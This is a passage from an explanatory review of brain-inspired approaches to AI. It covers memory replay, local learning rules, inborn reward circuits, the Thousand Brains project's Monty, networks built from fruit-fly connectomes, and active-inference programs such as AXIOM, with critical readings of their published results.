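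In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three datasets from that work and found a serious flaw. Brain recordings made seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading, and the earlier method had put neighbouring recordings into both the fitting set and the test set. A trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the LLMs did. Even a perfect match would show only that a brain and a model carry similar information about a sentence, which they could have learned in very different ways.

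### Fast and slow memory

The clearest proposed difference is in memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he kept many old ones and could still learn skills such as tracing a shape while watching it in a mirror.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained in 1995 why a brain might need two memory systems. They taught facts about animals to a network and then trained it on penguins alone. It quickly learned that penguins swim and can't fly, but the new training damaged what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the old examples, the network learned more slowly but kept both the old and new knowledge. On their theory, replay from the hippocampus does this mixing in the brain. Groups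 of cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire together while it explores tend to fire together again while it sleeps. Rats also learn a maze more slowly if experimenters interrupt the bursts of activity that accompany this replay.

An LLM's context window is roughly like the hippocampus, since it holds new material after one exposure. Unlike the brain, most deployed systems have nothing like replay, but adding it is a fairly ordinary engineering problem. DeepMind's Atari network already stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them.

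### Learning without backpropagation

A synapse has direct access only to the two neurons it joins and to chemicals around it, such as dopamine, and not to the distant error that backpropagation relies on. Neuroscientists therefore look for local learning rules, which use only the signals available at the synapse. The oldest such rule, from the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when its two neurons are active together.

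A local learning rule can still closely approximate backpropagation. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed this in 2017 with a predictive coding network, in which every connection changes according to local errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) proposes a cortical circuit for this kind of learning, in which neurons near the surface carry the errors and neurons in a deep layer carry the current estimates. The proposal is testable, because the error neurons should become quieter as an animal learns.

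Brains might also benefit from not learning by backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song et al., 2024) gives the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day the bear has an ear injury and hears nothing, but smells the salmon as usual. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that lead from the sight of the river to the sound of water. The expected smell depends on some of the same connections, so the bear would then expect less salmon too. In the paper's alternative, the network first settles into the activity that would fit what happened and only then changes its connections, which preserves the expectation of the smell. Networks that learned this way did better than backpropagation on several tasks of the sort that animals face. However, the advantage was modest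 and the networks were small, so the result falls far short of showing that a different learning rule would bring AGI within reach.

### Filling in any gap

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. It could predict the sight of a door opening from the sound of keys, for example, or the reverse. An LLM, by contrast, is trained only to predict the next token, so it must learn to fill in the missing words in "the quick brown fox … the lazy dog" as an extra skill.

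The visual system offers some support. *The primate claustrum as a hub* reports that when something hides part of a scene, neurons that respond to the hidden part still carry information about the surroundings. LLMs have shown a matching weakness in recalling facts in reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. People also have trouble with reversal, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards.

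Patel asked whether developers could train a model to predict every token from every other, and Marblestone agreed that this might be the way. Some vision models already learn by filling in blanks. But Marblestone worries that a model learns to fill only the kinds of gaps it was trained on, whereas the cortex may be able to choose a new gap on the spot. That may be true, but Marblestone also says that nobody knows what the cortex predicts.

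### Inborn drives

An LLM writes the word it predicts will come next, so learning to predict people's text makes it act somewhat like them. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that nothing in biology turns observations into behaviour so directly. A child who predicts that her mother will leave the room doesn't leave it herself. Brains need something besides prediction to make some outcomes worth pursuing. Byrnes compares this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, which would make random moves forever if its reward were always 0.

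Byrnes therefore divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and supplies rewards. The puzzle is how rewards that evolution fixed long ago can attach to things a person learns about later. In an essay for Asterisk explaining the theory, Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, even though evolution couldn't have wired in the concept of a scientist.

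Faces make a simpler case. Suppose a baby smiles at faces from birth and finds them rewarding:

1. The superior colliculus, a small visual centre in the brainstem, responds to a crude face-like pattern. It doesn't need to learn this.
2. The steering subsystem makes the baby smile and sends out a reward signal.
3. Meanwhile the cortex is learning what goes with what. Some of its neurons come to be active whenever the baby's father is near, because his voice, smell and footsteps occur together.
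4. A circuit that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns to predict the smile just before it happens. Each smile supplies the right answer, as the next word does for an LLM. Connections from the "father" neurons grow stronger because they help with the prediction. Connections from neurons that respond to the ceiling lamp fade, because the lamp is there whether or not the baby smiles.
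5. Eventually the father's footsteps are enough to activate the Thought Assessor. Its output goes to the steering subsystem, which can then produce the smile and the reward with no face in view.

A learned concept now triggers an inborn reward, even though the steering subsystem still contains no concept of a father. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, for reactions such as flinching, crying and laughing.

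Evidence supports parts of this theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to its own compartments of a learning centre, which looks like many separate teaching signals. A young songbird's dopamine neurons fire when one of its notes comes closer to the song it remembers from its tutor, so a reward can depend on something the bird has learned. A survey of the mouse brain found an unusually large share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which Marblestone reads as a sign that evolution put its detailed instructions there. This is weaker evidence than the fly and songbird findings, since regions that control breathing, temperature and hormones might need many cell types anyway. Marblestone accepts that the details of the theory are far from validated.

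Byrnes's argument also assumes that the cortex starts out nearly blank, an assumption many researchers reject. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe the cortex contains inborn specialised parts. Others compare evolution to pre-training, which would make a newborn's cortex like an already trained network. O'Reilly, of the penguin experiment, agrees with Byrnes on this point.

### Do the rewards matter more than the architecture?

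A learning system needs an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the third, because they like simple goals such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have given different parts of the brain many specific goals at different ages, which together work as a curriculum.

A computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) shows how this could work. It learned from videos with one built-in hint, that a thing which sets another object moving is probably a hand. It used these moments as examples to learn to recognise hands in general, without anyone labelling them. It could then learn to tell where people were looking, on the assumption that their eyes tend to follow their hands. The model is good evidence that the right inborn hint can make a hard concept much easier to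 learn, though the study didn't compare the value of better hints with that of a better architecture.

The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that expert reasoning doesn't require such a curriculum, since LLMs reached that level with much simpler goals. Richer rewards might matter more for learning from little data, or for deciding what is worth doing when nobody has set a task.

A rival view is that deep learning already captures how the cortex learns. The local rules that imitate backpropagation support this view, as do some dopamine recordings. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) uses a deep network to reproduce dopamine signals in part of the striatum, as long as the error compares the reward with a prediction based on the stimulus alone rather than on all the network's inputs. Marblestone takes the view seriously, and told Patel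 that the cortex might run crude versions of backpropagation through a few layers, much like a model trained on several kinds of data.

If the cortex learns roughly as deep networks do, that would support Marblestone's thesis, because more of the brain's advantage would have to come from its rewards and memory, which engineers could try adding to existing networks. It would weaken Byrnes's view, because he expects AGI to need a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has yet invented. So far no experiment has identified such an algorithm in the cortex.

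### Lifelong learning without copying the brain

Sutton wants an agent that learns from reward throughout its life, and doesn't think building one requires imitating the brain. His design, OaK (short for "Options and Knowledge"), starts with no built-in knowledge of its world. The agent picks out features of its experience, makes each one a goal, learns ways to reach it (the "options"), learns what each option leads to, and uses what it has learned to plan. It then looks for new features and repeats the process. OaK is still mostly a plan. Lee and Hosangadi (2026), in *LIFE*, report that it has no complete implementation and that its components are spread across separate codebases. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argued with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data, and has since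 founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue that aim. Learning from experience has had its most famous successes in games like Go, where the rules are exact and the program can play millions of times, but a lifelong learner in the ordinary world would have neither advantage.

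## Can AI be built by copying the cortex and its wiring?

Sutton sees no need to imitate the brain, but several groups are trying to copy it. Some start from a theory of what a small piece of cortex does and write software that does the same. Others skip the theory and use a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and their connections, as the design of an artificial network.

### Mountcastle's column

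In 1957 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle reported on how neurons in a cat's cortex respond to touch. When his electrode went straight down, the neurons along its path all responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. When it went in at an angle, the responses changed every fraction of a millimetre. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of vertical columns, each roughly half a millimetre across, whose neurons work together.

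In 1978, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every cortical column carries out the same basic operation, because the cortex has similar layers and types of cell almost everywhere. On this view, visual cortex processes sight and auditory cortex processes sound because of where their inputs come from. If so, engineers would have to work out only one circuit, which they could then copy. Experiments on newborn ferrets support the idea. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes into the pathway that normally carries sound, and the auditory cortex developed neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do.

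Other evidence, which Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005), weakens the case for columns. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns in their visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, and some have none, with no known difference in how well they see. Neurons that respond to lines at particular angles form columns in cats and monkeys but are scattered in rats. The cortex isn't perfectly uniform either. A monkey's main visual area has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as other areas, and motor cortex has barely any of the layer that receives most of the input in sensory areas.

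These findings are stronger evidence against the column as a physical unit than against a shared way of learning. Byrnes's theory needs only the shared way of learning, so it could be true even without columns. The findings are a bigger problem for the Thousand Brains theory, because it gives each column a specific job.

### The Thousand Brains theory

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex and a plan for building AI on it. Hawkins thinks that every cortical column learns models of whole objects, even though each column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina. On the usual account of vision, early areas of the cortex detect edges, later areas combine them into shapes, and only the last areas recognise a whole object such as a cup.

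A cortical column can model a whole object from a small sensory patch because the patch moves. As a fingertip slides over a cup, the column records what the finger feels and where on the cup it feels it. These locations are coordinates in a reference frame fixed to the cup, so the handle keeps the same coordinates however the cup is turned. Thousands of columns each build their own model of the cup this way, then compare their results to reach a consistent one.

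The idea of a built-in coordinate system comes from grid cells, which researchers discovered in 2005 in a region next to the hippocampus. As a rat crosses a floor, each grid cell fires at points that form a regular triangular pattern, and a group of these cells tracks where the rat is. Hawkins proposes that every column has similar cells for tracking positions on objects, and he extends this to abstract subjects such as mathematics. The theory's central claim, that a single column holds a model of a whole object, is still a hypothesis because no recording has yet shown such a column.

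### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first program built on the theory. It uses a learning module in place of a column and doesn't simulate neurons. The module stores an object as a set of points in three dimensions, each with a location, the angle of the surface there, and features such as colour.

Suppose Monty has learned a mug and a soup can, both 10 centimetres tall, and now faces the mug. A sensor module takes in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with a depth reading for each pixel. It calculates the location, surface angle, curvature and colour at the centre of the patch, and passes these few numbers to the learning module.

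The patch shows a curved wall, which fits many places on both objects. The learning module lists these possibilities as hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, the way the object is turned, the sensor's location on it, and an evidence score. When the sensor moves, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

new location on the object = old location + movement, turned to match the hypothesised orientation

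When the sensor starts halfway up the 10-centimetre mug and rises 3 centimetres, it ends up 8 centimetres from the base if the mug is upright, but 2 centimetres from the base if the mug is upside down. For each possibility, the module looks up what its model contains near that location and compares this with the new observation. A good match raises that possibility's evidence score, and a surface at the wrong angle lowers it. The wrong colour never lowers it, so a blue banana can still count as a banana.

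Here is how the scores might change if a match added 1 and a mismatch took 1 away:

| What the sensor finds | Upright mug | Upside-down mug | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved wall, halfway up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curved wall, 3 cm higher | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Handle | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Open rim at the top | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The sensor can wander at random, but Monty can also choose a useful place to look. When the mug and the can are tied at 2, the learning module lines up its two models and finds the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can. That point is on the handle, and the module sends it to the motor system as a goal. The handle rules out the can but not the upside-down mug, so the next goal is the top edge. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin.

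Several learning modules, each with its own patch, can identify an object sooner by voting. Suppose module A's patch is on the rim of a mug and module B's is 6 centimetres away. For each of its leading hypotheses, A calculates where on the object B's patch would have to be and sends B the result. B then raises the scores of its own hypotheses that put it near that spot. The modules therefore agree on a mug only if both have found something that might belong to one and their positions on it fit together.

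### How well it works

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects, such as a mug, a fork and a box of crackers, presented one at a time in a simulator. During training, the researchers showed Monty each object in 14 orientations and supplied the object's name and orientation each time. Monty then recognised 98.6% of the objects in those orientations and 93.0% in new ones. It recognised 88.1% when the researchers also added noise to the measurements, and 73.1% when they then made every object the same bright blue. Its training had included neither noise nor false colours. Image-recognition networks tend to rely more on texture than people do, so Monty's reliance on shape distinguishes it from them.

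Choosing where to look helped Monty only a little. When the sensor followed an object's surface like a fingertip, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting among extra modules helped more, because Monty then needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate.

The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the network design behind LLMs to images. The transformers saw each whole object at once, in colour and with depth, while Monty had to stay at one viewpoint. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% in new orientations, and a transformer trained only on the same images recognised about 30%. Monty reached 88% after eight views, or 616 examples in all. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as quickly, but it was much worse at working out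 their orientation.

To test continual learning, the researchers taught the objects one after another and never showed the earlier ones again. Monty's accuracy on all the objects so far fell only slightly as their number grew, while the transformer forgot old objects as it learned new ones. The test favoured Monty, which starts a new model for each labelled object, so learning the fork can't overwrite the mug. Any program that stored its examples by name would have the same advantage. The transformer also had no replay of old examples to protect it from forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues respond to part of this objection by pointing out that Monty isn't simply using more storage. Its models of all 77 objects take up about 4 million numbers, while the transformer has 86 million weights.

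### A very cheap learner

Monty learned the 77 objects with about 34,000 times fewer operations than the transformer trained from scratch. The paper misprints this figure, but its counts of images and training rounds imply it. Monty used 528 million times fewer operations than the pre-trained transformer. Nearly all of that difference comes from the pre-training, which went through 14 million photographs 90 times. Other projects can reuse the resulting network. If we count only the extra training on household objects, the ratio falls to about 11,000.

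That is still far less computation. If each of an image's 196 patches counts as a token, the rule of thumb for training compute implies that the transformer trained from scratch used roughly 8 × 10^15 FLOP. Monty would then have used about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which an H100 could do in well under a millisecond. The count excludes the simulator's computation.

Much of the saving comes from knowledge that the programmers built in. Monty starts with three-dimensional space, rotation, and a rule for keeping track of position, while a transformer has to learn from pictures that objects have three dimensions. Chollet's measure of intelligence would count this geometry as prior knowledge. Building it in is a good way to save computation if it also helps with everything else an intelligent system has to learn, as Hawkins expects. If it helps only with solid objects, the saving won't carry over to other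 kinds of learning.

The computation Monty needs to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects, recognising one would take about a thousand times as many operations as with 77. The researchers hope to avoid this by merging models that share parts.

Recognising mugs is a long way from general intelligence. The tests didn't cover objects that move or change, objects made up of other objects, learning without labels, or actions that alter the world. Clay and colleagues want their design to do anything the cortex can, including language and understanding other people, though they would leave some tasks, such as predicting protein shapes, to deep learning. Abstract subjects will probably be the hardest test, because it isn't clear what would count as a location or a movement in contract law or number theory, as it is on a mug. LLMs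 already do advanced mathematics without built-in reference frames.

### A network wired like a fly's brain

Researchers can copy a connectome without knowing what a column computes. They usually choose the fruit fly, because complete maps of its brain exist. The larva's brain has about 3,000 neurons. The newest map covers an adult male's brain and nerve cord. People still need years to check and label such a map, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

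*Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) turned the larva's map into a network with about 65,000 fixed connections. Only the parts that feed data in and read answers out were trained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network got 58% right, against 52% for a baseline with the same number of trained weights. On handwritten digits it got 98%, against the baseline's 97%.

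These are weak tests of the fly's wiring. The baseline had a middle layer of fixed random weights, so the comparison didn't include an ordinary network in which every layer learns. Yu and colleagues also didn't test a scrambled version of the fly's wiring. The figure of 65,000 connections understates the model's size, because the input layer has about 1.3 million more trained weights, which connect the 3,072 numbers in each CIFAR-10 image to 430 sensory neurons.

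The claim that a fly network is ten times as efficient as a transformer seems to come from the same paper. Its abstract describes the network's chess accuracy as "nearly 10x better than any size transformer", which refers to the share of puzzles solved after training on only 10,000 games. The fly-based system solved about 59%, which would put the transformers near 6%. The researchers didn't measure energy or count operations. With a million games, the fly-based system improved only to 63%, and the larger transformers did about as well.

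Even the result for 10,000 games may owe little to the fly's wiring, because the board first passed through another network that the researchers had trained. That network received each piece's possible moves, with labels for which were legal and which captured or defended something. The transformers received only a line of text describing the board. A different version of the system solved 91.7% of the puzzles and beat a transformer with 9 million parameters, but it used a conventional search six turns ahead, and the transformer used no search.

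### Does the exact wiring matter?

The standard test is to scramble the connections. Researchers take two of them, say from neuron A to B and from C to D, and replace them with A to D and C to B. After millions of such swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before, but different partners. If the scrambled network does just as well, the specific pairing of neurons in the fly wasn't the reason the original network succeeded.

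Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, built a network of 166,700 units and 25.6 million connections from the wiring map of the male fly, and trained the strength of every connection from scratch. In one task, the network added pairs of numbers with sums of up to 100. On pairs left out of training, the network with the real wiring got 92.8% right, while versions with scrambled wiring got 67.9%. In the other task, the network received simulated signals from a fly's legs and had to match them to sentences, such as one about whether pressure on one leg came before movement in another. The network with the real wiring got 61.6% right and the scrambled versions got 44.2%, where guessing would get 16.7%. In a larger comparison, none of 20 scrambled networks did as well as the one with the real wiring.

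This is good evidence that a fly's wiring can help with tasks flies never face. It doesn't show that the wiring is efficient, since a network with 25.6 million trained weights still got about one in fourteen simple sums wrong. The helpful feature might also be quite simple. About 30% of the fly's connections have a partner that runs the opposite way, and scrambling the wiring reduces this to about 0.5%. If these two-way links explain the advantage, engineers could add them to a network without a map of the fly's brain.

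Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) found in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* that random wiring could do better than a fly's on visual tasks. A network based on an adult fly's brain told circles from stars 64% of the time, while one with randomly chosen connections managed 70%. Random connections tend to be much longer, so the researchers removed some until the total length matched the fly's, and the random network still did better. The fly's wiring beat only the two controls that also kept its mix of short and long connections, so the abstract's claim that the fly wins at equal wiring cost is too strong. Keeping connections short matters for a fly but not for a network in software, which has no physical wiring.

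The result can also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) examined a model of the fly's visual system that seemed to learn faster than a random network, but both had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random weights, the fly model's error was no longer lower, although Dhiman followed only the first ten steps of training.

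A connectome shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how easily each neuron fires or how fast its synapses change, so modellers have to choose those values. They often adjust them until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the scrambled version they compare it with. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) measured how much this matters in a model of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. One part of the real wiring did 9 percentage points better than a scrambled version, both with values chosen in the usual way and when each network had its own best values. When Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring did 9 points worse. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn the task at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something.

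Other features passed all of Liu's tests. For example, the model learned better when reward and punishment used separate dopamine neurons. Cho and colleagues chose their settings while developing their method and then used them for all their networks, so their result needs a similar check.

The exact wiring may matter mostly for controlling where activity spreads. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, compared the fly larva's network with 1,000 scrambled versions, without training any of them. Scrambling hardly changed the overall strength of the response. But when only a few neurons received input, activity stayed within about a fifth of the real network, while it spread through two thirds of a scrambled one. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) compared networks that evolved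 from real and scrambled wiring, and found that the outcome depended on how the scrambling treated the connections at the inputs and outputs. Wiring that suits a fly's senses and muscles might be of little use to a machine with different ones.

Engineers can also borrow the general plan of a fly's visual system without copying its exact wiring. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyVision, a network with parallel pathways and feedback loops like the fly's. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photograph, FlyVision classified 66.25% of images correctly with 3.7 million parameters. ResNet18, a small standard network from 2015, got 69.25% with 11.7 million. But FlyVision used about four times as many operations per image, partly because its feedback loops repeat calculations. On chest X-rays, a smaller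 version was slightly more accurate than ResNet18 with about a third of the operations. A network with fewer parameters can therefore need more or less computation, so efficiency comparisons need to include the number of operations.

### Flourish

The company Flourish is betting that the cortex holds an algorithm worth copying. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025. It has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). Another investor is the fund Catalio, which employs one of the researchers behind the fly network that played chess. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, also funds research into how the brain produces intelligence.

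Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, or about 600 watts if the brain uses 20. The company is aiming for 50 watts. It plans to study cortical columns in its own laboratory, using electron microscopes that can reveal individual synapses. It had no working system to show at launch, but it expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a continually learning model on consumer devices before then.

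The main objection is that nobody yet knows what a column computes, or whether all columns compute the same thing. Better microscopes may not settle either question. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses, along with recordings from some 75,000 of its neurons, but neuroscientists still disagree about what a column does. Liu's results suggest this is partly because a wiring diagram leaves out how neurons respond and how synapses change, and a learning algorithm depends on both.

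Hawkins has proposed a candidate for the cortex's algorithm. Monty shows that this candidate can work on household objects, but not that the cortex uses it, because the programmers wrote the geometry in directly and simulated no neurons. Nobody can calculate whether 50 watts would be enough to run the cortex's algorithm until someone finds it.

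## Do explicit models of objects and places let machines learn faster?

Monty learns household objects with little computation because its programmers built three-dimensional space into it. Several other projects similarly build in the idea that the world consists of objects that move, or of places joined by paths, and let the machine learn the details. Their goal is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. If a machine doesn't have to discover that there are objects, it may need much less experience to learn what they do.

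### Active inference

Some of this work draws on active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It holds that agents perceive and act so as to reduce the mismatch between their model and what they sense. Friston measures the mismatch by a quantity called free energy:

free energy = sum over all states s of q(s) × ln[q(s) ÷ p(s, o)]

Here q(s) is how strongly the agent believes the world is in state s, and p(s, o) is the probability, under its model, that the world is in state s and the agent observes o.

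Suppose a cleaning robot is either in the kitchen or in the hall, and its model makes the two equally likely. Its floor sensor is unreliable. It reports "tile" 80% of the time in the kitchen and 20% of the time in the hall. If it now reports "tile", then p(kitchen, tile) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and p(hall, tile) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The free energy depends on what the robot believes:

| Belief in kitchen | Belief in hall | Free energy |
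|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

Free energy is lowest at 0.8, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives (0.4 ÷ 0.5). The remaining 0.69 measures how surprising the reading was, and no change of belief can remove it. With two states, using Bayes' rule directly would be easier. With many interacting objects, the exact calculation takes too long, so programs search for beliefs that bring free energy close to its minimum.

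To choose an action, the agent compares plans by the free energy it expects from each. In practice, this favours plans likely to bring reward or information. If the robot's charger is in the kitchen and the robot is 80% sure of where it is, it could set off at once. But using its camera to settle its location would provide 0.50 units of information, compared with 0.13 from a second floor-sensor reading. If looking takes little effort, the robot should do that first.

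A common criticism is that the theory can fit almost anything. It represents desires as expectations, so an animal "expects" a certain body temperature and acts to make that expectation true. With suitable expectations, nearly any behaviour reduces free energy, so the theory by itself predicts little, and the evidence has to come from particular programs built on it.

### AXIOM, step by step

The best-known such program is *AXIOM* (2025), from VERSES AI, a company in Vancouver where Friston was chief scientist. It learns to play simple video games from the images on the screen. In a game with a ball and a paddle, it would work like this:

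1. The program turns each pixel into five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. It then explains the whole image as a small set of coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a colour, a width and a height, and counts as one object.
2. It sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever it learns about one red ball applies to every red ball.
3. It builds up a library of simple motions that all objects share. Each is a linear formula that gives an object's next state from its present one. For a falling ball, the formula might be: new height = old height − 2.
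4. It learns which motion follows in which situation, given the type of object, the nearest other object and its distance, the player's action, and any points won or lost. When the ball is a few pixels above the paddle, "falling" gives way to "rising".
5. If no existing component explains a new observation well enough, the program adds one on the spot. It can therefore learn from a single event.
6. Every 500 frames, it tries merging components of the interaction model. Suppose the ball once hit the bottom of the screen on the left and lost a point, and later did the same on the right. A merged component predicts the same loss in the middle, where the ball has never landed.
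7. To choose its moves, the program imagines between 64 and 512 possible futures and prefers those with the most expected reward and information.

AXIOM has no neural network, doesn't use backpropagation and doesn't store old frames to train on, so it is non-statistical by Voss's narrow definition. It is still statistical in the ordinary sense, because it models data as a mixture of overlapping clusters, which is a standard statistical method.

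### How AXIOM scored

The VERSES team tested AXIOM on ten games that it had designed for the purpose, with 10,000 steps of play in each. It compared AXIOM with two deep-learning programs known for learning from little experience. One, BBF, learns which actions pay off without building a world model. The other, DreamerV3, learns a world model with a neural network. These are the total rewards, averaged over ten runs:

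| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games, including Gold and Hunt, where the other methods had hardly begun to learn. It tied for first in two more. It came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text says that it did at least as well as the other methods in every game.

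AXIOM is also small, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. That didn't always make it faster. On one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, AXIOM needed 18 milliseconds per step to update its model and another 252 to 534 to plan, so 10,000 steps take 45 to 92 minutes. DreamerV3 would need almost three hours. BBF learned less from each step of play than AXIOM did, but it doesn't plan ahead and would need only about 22 minutes.

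The team also removed parts of AXIOM to see what each contributed. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, so generalising from single events clearly matters in those games. When the team removed the reward for information, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, including from −68 to −7 in Cross. Many of these differences are within the noise, and the reward might help over a longer game. But it is the part of AXIOM's planning that comes most directly from active inference, and the results give little evidence that it helps. AXIOM's performance seems to come mostly from its assumptions about objects.

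Those assumptions suited the games, where every object was a single-coloured shape of the kind AXIOM's blobs can describe. When the researchers changed the objects' shapes halfway through a game, AXIOM coped well. When they changed the colours, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, unless the researchers set it to identify objects by shape. They also confirmed that BBF and DreamerV3 improve with more play in the games where the two had seemed to learn nothing. AXIOM's advantage is therefore an early lead, and this test doesn't show how long it would last.

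### What became of VERSES

The designers hoped that later versions would learn such assumptions from data and move on to Atari games and Minecraft. The company stopped its AI work before it could help much with these plans. Its founders resigned in February 2026 (VERSES AI, 2026). In April it licensed its technology, including AXIOM, to Prodigii for an initial fee of $350,000, according to VERSES AI's *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026). On June 18, VERSES AI said that it was ending its AI operations, and Friston resigned. The interim chief executive and the finance chief left within two weeks, and in July the company warned that it might not be able to continue.

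A company can fail for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. AXIOM's code and games are public, so anyone could build on the work, but no outside group seems to have published a replication yet.

### Maps from ambiguous sensations

An agent can have trouble working out where it is because different places can look the same, a problem that AXIOM's games mostly avoid. Dileep George, who earlier worked on a theory of the cortex at Hawkins's company Numenta, developed a method for handling this problem with Rikhye and other colleagues. They present it as a model of the hippocampus in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021).

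A building might have two identical white corridors, one leading from the bedroom to the bathroom and the other from the kitchen to the garden. A model that tracks only the current observation has a single state for "white corridor", so it predicts that someone coming from the bedroom is as likely to reach the garden as the bathroom. A clone-structured graph has several copies, or clones, of each observation. Training assigns one clone of "white corridor" to the route from the bedroom and another to the route from the kitchen, so the model can make a separate prediction for each route.

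The program has to infer which clone it is in. It starts with random estimates of how likely each clone is to lead to each other clone after each action. It uses these estimates to infer which clones it was probably in at every step of its past experience, then updates the estimates from that reconstruction. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. To plan a route, it fixes its current clone and the goal clone, and infers the most likely actions in between.

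George and colleagues tested this in a simulated room with 48 places but only four floor colours, so the colour at any place gave the agent little information about its location. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the program had recovered the room's layout without any built-in information that rooms have two dimensions or that one of its actions meant "north". In another test, it explored two overlapping rooms separately and detected the overlap, although one room also contained a decoy patch identical to the shared part.

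Learning a map from so little information per step is impressive, but it is slow. The walk took about a thousand steps for every place in the room, though learning gets easier with more colours. The benefit comes afterwards, because the finished map can be used for any goal. The program also had difficulty with size. In a large empty room of 9 by 11 places, with distinctive sensations only near the walls, it confused some of the places in the middle.

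Later work tries to extend the idea. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) combines clone graphs with active inference to reuse the structure of one task in another. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) notes that the original method works in fairly small, unchanging environments, and that it is unclear how to apply it to rich images. It proposes rebuilding the clone graph so that gradient descent can train it. That may well work, but it would move clone graphs closer to the deep learning that brain-inspired researchers often want to replace.

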